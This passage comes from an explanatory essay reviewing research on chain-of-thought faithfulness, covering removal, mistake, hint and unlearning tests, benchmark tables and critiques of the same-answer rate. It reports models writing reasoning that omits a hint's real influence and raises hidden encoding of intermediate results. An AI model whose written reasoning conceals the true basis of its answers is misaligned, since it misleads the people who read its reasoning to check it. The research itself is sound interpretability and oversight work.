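The planted mistakes are better evidence, because they can lead a model to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise get right with or without its CoT. High accuracy therefore doesn't limit this score in the way it limits the same-answer rate, yet the area was still only 0.07 on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.52 on AQuA. This suggests that the 175-billion-parameter model depended less on its CoT for questions it could answer directly. However, the model went on writing after each mistake, so it may have noticed the error and corrected it in the text, which is more likely on an easy question. Lanham and colleagues also ran this test at only one model size, so it supports a difference between tasks but not directly between sizes.

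Bentham and colleagues find it implausible that capable models would reason differently from people whenever they solve a task well. This objection seems weak for the easier benchmarks. Most people who know that the skin is the body's largest organ don't work it out in steps, and would come up with reasons only if asked. The objection is stronger for a problem like the Huhulian one, where most people would need to do the multiplication.

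### Later evidence on more capable models

Tests that don't rely on removing the CoT have given different results for capable models. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* examines three reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to solve reasoning tasks and based on Qwen-2.5, Gemini-2 and DeepSeek-V3-Base. The test adds a cue to an MMLU question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When a model switches to D, the test checks whether its CoT describes the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1's CoT did in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model.

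This score counts only the cases where the cue changed the answer, so a model isn't penalized just for answering correctly both times. On this test, the stronger reasoner was also more faithful, the opposite of what the 2023 size study would suggest, though this comparison is about training rather than size.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful CoTs even when prompts contained no cue designed to bias the answer. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models trained to think before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

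Neither result refutes the claim that capable models rely less on their CoTs for easy questions. A model could answer a science question without needing its CoT and still mention a professor's hint when the hint changes its answer. But the results count against the broader claim that CoTs become less faithful as models become more capable. The same-answer rate is poor evidence for that claim, and it gets poorer as accuracy rises. A model that is 99% accurate with and without CoT can change its answer on at most 2% of the questions. Using the score on a strong model therefore requires questions that the model often gets wrong without its CoT.

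## Whether an unchanged answer means unfaithful reasoning

Even if we could completely remove the effect of accuracy from the same-answer rate, it would still measure how much the model relies on its CoT. We can't infer from this whether the CoT is faithful, because a model can rely on an unfaithful CoT or not rely on a faithful one.

Suppose a model can solve the Huhulian problem without writing anything. It multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 internally, gets 7.2%, and writes out the same multiplication when asked for its reasoning. Deleting the text wouldn't change the answer, so the same-answer rate counts this question toward unfaithfulness, even though the text accurately describes what the model did. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls such a CoT a transcript of earlier reasoning that also produces the answer directly.

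Conversely, an answer can depend on written reasoning that leaves out a real reason for it. Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B an AQuA problem, and the model chose E. When the prompt included a hint toward B, the correct answer, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. If it would not have chosen B without that derivation, its answer depended on text that left out the hint's influence.

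Some definitions of faithfulness require the answer to depend on the CoT. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning faithful only if the question affects the answer solely through the CoT. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three requirements. The CoT must contain enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), it must capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer (completeness), and the answer must causally depend on it (necessity). A CoT can meet any one of these without the others, and removing the CoT tests only necessity.

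Under both definitions, the model that solves the Huhulian problem internally is unfaithful even if its text is accurate. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which the 2023 and 2024 papers both cite, it is faithful, and reliance is at most evidence of faithfulness. Similarly, Bentham and colleagues call reliance a proxy and say the 2023 interpretation depends on treating post-hoc reasoning as less faithful.

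### Why reliance might matter anyway

The best reason to measure reliance is practical. If a model's answer depends on its CoT, checking the CoT means checking something that helped produce the answer, so a mistake in the multiplication is a reason to distrust the 7.2%. If the model never used the written multiplication, whether it is correct is much weaker evidence about the answer. Lanham and colleagues give a different reason, that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if it isn't post-hoc.

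The essay mostly criticizes this research, but it also gives another reason. A model can do only a limited number of sequential computing steps before it writes the next word. If a problem needs more, the model has to put intermediate results in the text, where a person can read them. For such problems, reliance on the text suggests that the reader is seeing results the model went on to use, unless the model has encoded them in some hidden way.

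But an explanation that the model didn't need can still be true. People often explain things they knew at once, and we don't normally call these explanations false. The essay also questions the test that plants mistakes. In its thought experiment, an experimenter takes control of someone's voice, makes them state that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just before they name the main language of Paris. Answering "French" contradicts what they have just said, but it is the right answer. A model that does the equivalent counts as unfaithful on the mistakes test, but that result tells us little about the explanation it would have written itself.

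Unneeded text seems to be common. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models on seven benchmarks. After each step of a CoT, they estimated from the model's internal states whether it had already committed to the correct answer, and compared this with whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two matched on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the text continued after the internal signal had settled. Corrupting such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged.

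These results show that a CoT can be a poor guide to when a model reached its answer, but not that the reasons it gives are wrong. A person who solves a problem at a glance can still give the right reasons when explaining it afterward.

### Scores against human labels

If reliance is a good proxy for faithfulness, CoTs that the answer depends on should usually be faithful. Angdembay and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues' set of CoTs with human faithfulness labels. The CoTs come from four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) and cover logic, algebra, common misconceptions and hard biology questions.

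One of the scores they tested is a descendant of the 2023 tests. It removes one step of the CoT at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer *a* changes. For a CoT with *T* steps, the score is

$$\text{step-removal score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid \text{CoT}) - P(a \mid \text{CoT without step } i)\right|$$

A high score means the answer depends on the individual steps, which is supposed to indicate faithfulness. The same-answer rate instead removes the whole CoT and records only whether the answer changes. In both measures, reliance on the CoT counts as a sign of faithfulness.

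The researchers scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful CoT as more suspect than a random faithful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table covers 633 CoTs from the two open models, Llama and Qwen.

| Signal of unfaithfulness | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Low step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
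| Suspicion score from GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

A wrong answer alone predicts the "unfaithful" label fairly well. The step-removal score does worse than guessing, because unfaithful CoTs tend to score higher than faithful ones. Among incorrect answers, its result of 0.470 is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Among correct answers, where the score should separate real solutions from post-hoc ones, unfaithful CoTs clearly tend to score higher.

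The researchers argue that a model which has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its score is low even though its CoT is faithful. A rationalization written to reach a particular answer may be closely tied to that answer, so removing a step has a larger effect. The average scores for correct answers fit this account. They were 0.230 for CoTs labelled faithful and 0.405 for those labelled post-hoc. The researchers conclude that the score measures how tightly the answer and the text are coupled.

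Across all four models, annotators marked 45% of the CoTs with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. The same-answer rate, however, tends to score accurate models as unfaithful. Both findings could be true, because the first compares individual CoTs and the second compares models. But the same-answer rate counts a question toward unfaithfulness whenever the model gets it right both with and without its CoT, so it is hard to see how this measure could agree with the annotators' labels.

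Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators plausibly knew whether each answer was correct when they judged the CoT. If so, the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness may partly reflect how they labelled the data. An earlier release of the labels shows a smaller gap (52% to 23%). The annotators' knowledge can't easily explain the 0.333, though, because all the answers in that group are correct.

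The researchers also built a set of CoTs without human labels. They kept cases where a model first answered wrongly, then gave the correct answer after a hint, and never mentioned the hint. They compared these with CoTs for problems the model had solved unaided. The step-removal score again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. A model can probably do without individual steps on problems it solves unaided, so the researchers treat this result as support for their explanation rather than as fully independent evidence.

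The annotators also couldn't see the models' internal reasoning. Their labels may therefore partly reflect how plausible a CoT seemed, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep separate from faithfulness.

### Cases where researchers know the reason

One way to avoid this problem is to give a model a known reason for its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of altered models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one model receives the false information that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other that London is. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first model but not to the second.

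A good score should rate the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one. The table shows how often three of the 2023 tests did so in the February 2025 preprint, where guessing would score 0.5. All three tests use the change in the answer's probability. The filler test is the closest to the same-answer rate because it replaces the whole CoT with dots.

| Task | Model | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler |
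|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.752 | 0.493 | 0.824 |
| Fact checking | Gemma-2-9B | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.280 |
| Analogies | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.501 | 0.580 | 0.554 |
| Analogies | Gemma-2-9B | 0.300 | 0.599 | 0.551 |
| Counting objects | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.468 | 0.579 | 0.432 |
| Counting objects | Gemma-2-9B | 0.286 | 0.417 | 0.266 |
| Multi-step questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.490 | 0.440 | 0.515 |
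| Multi-step questions | Gemma-2-9B | 0.465 | 0.550 | 0.470 |

The averages are 0.46 for early answering, 0.51 for adding mistakes and 0.49 for filler. Early answering and filler did well on fact checking with Qwen but did worse than guessing on the same task with Gemma.

Versions that record only whether the answer changed, as the same-answer rate does, did far worse. On fact checking with Qwen, early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.030. A yes-or-no score often gives both explanations the same value, and a tie counts as a failure. The low result therefore means that such a score can rarely distinguish two explanations, not that it preferred the unfaithful one 97% of the time.

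The study depends on the alterations working. A check suggested that they nearly always did for fact checking but failed more often than not for analogies, so the analogy results deserve less weight. The explanations were also synthetic rather than written by the models. Even so, the results give little reason to trust these scores. Wang and colleagues still use early answering and filler as their main perturbation tests, and cite Zaman and Srivastava's study as showing that they are among the most reliable metrics, but even the most reliable metrics may do little better than guessing.

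Angdembay and colleagues also cite *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva that tested perturbation metrics on constructed cases with known labels. It too reports AUROCs below 0.5. Marasović also worked on the 2024 replication.

Jia and colleagues compared two reasoning models on hard science questions, using only cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four frontier models used as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its CoTs and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The researchers therefore treated Qwen as the more faithful model and checked whether their measures agreed.

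One measure blocks the model's access to the CoT while it answers and calculates how far its answer probabilities shift. With *P* for the prompt, *C* for the CoT and *A* for the answer, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

This measure is a graded counterpart to the same-answer rate. It is zero if removing the CoT changes nothing, and a larger value should mean a more faithful CoT. But the value was smaller for Qwen, the model expected to be more faithful, so the measure ranked the two models in the wrong order. A measure of how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the CoT ranked them as expected. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models and assumes that admitting to a hint is a good standard for faithfulness.

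### Removing the reasoning from the weights

The replication had suggested that a capable model may hold the content of its reasoning in its weights and use it even without writing it down. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), again including Marasović, tested this idea in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They argue that deleting a sentence from the CoT doesn't delete the knowledge from the model, which may reconstruct what is missing.

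Their method splits a CoT written by the model into sentences. For each sentence, they briefly retrain a separate copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less likely, changing only layers that earlier research had linked to stored facts. They then ask the altered copy the original question without a CoT. If its answer differs from the original model's, they count the sentence as faithful. They count the whole CoT as faithful if at least one of its sentences is.

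Retraining might also change the answer by damaging the model in general, so the researchers checked for this. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, the altered copies kept at least 94.8% of their answers on average, and accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The researchers used only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without its CoT. Under the same-answer rate, these cases would all count toward unfaithfulness. Yet across four models and four datasets, unlearning a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the CoTs. Unlearning changed more answers than planted mistakes did in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The table shows results for the two datasets that the 2023 study also used.

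| Model | ARC-Challenge, unlearning | ARC-Challenge, mistakes | OpenBookQA, unlearning | OpenBookQA, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 16% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 31% | 69% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 32% | 60% | 36% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% | 28% | 46% | 38% |

The altered models often reasoned differently too. In 67% to 94% of sampled cases where the answer had changed, depending on the model and dataset, another language model judged that the new CoT supported a different answer from the old one.

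This is the most direct evidence that an unchanged answer doesn't imply an unfaithful CoT, but it has limits. An answer may stay the same after unlearning because the CoT was unfaithful, because the unlearning failed, or because the model had another valid way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness.

The score could also overstate faithfulness. Some steps state the conclusion, and unlearning one might change the answer without showing that the model used the reasons before it. Even when a step contains a relevant fact, the test shows only that the answer depends on that fact, not that the model combined its facts as the CoT describes. The researchers studied multiple-choice questions in English and avoided arithmetic, which is harder to unlearn, so they didn't test problems like the Huhulian one.

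The results also do not rule out the 2023 claim about model size. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter one on all four datasets, as Lanham and colleagues would predict. But these are only two models, and the larger one may just have more ways to reach the same answer.

Later researchers have also focused on cases where the answer stays the same. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests only these cases so that the accuracy gained from a CoT can't distort the result. The test finds concepts that are active inside the model both when it answers directly and when it uses a CoT. It then removes them from the direct-answer run and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

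### What an omitted hint shows

Hint tests, such as the one given to DeepSeek-R1, check whether a CoT mentions one influence on the answer, not whether the reasons it gives are true.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a CoT that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. In their experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the CoTs failed the hint test in every setting. But when they applied the unlearning test to failed CoTs from Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of those they could test contained a step that counted as faithful.

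They also sampled many CoTs for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 CoTs mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, but below 50% for the other two models. They interpret the increase in this chance with more samples as a sign that the CoTs are incomplete. For hints in metadata or visual markings, extra samples made little difference. A mention in one CoT also doesn't help someone reading another that omits the hint.

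Their last experiment separates the hint's direct influence from its influence through the text. They took a CoT that the model had written after seeing the professor's hint, but that didn't mention it. They then paired this CoT with the original question, without the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely, so the CoT was not purely post-hoc; its text helped move the model toward that answer. But a reader would see only the arguments for the answer and couldn't tell that the professor's opinion had shaped them.
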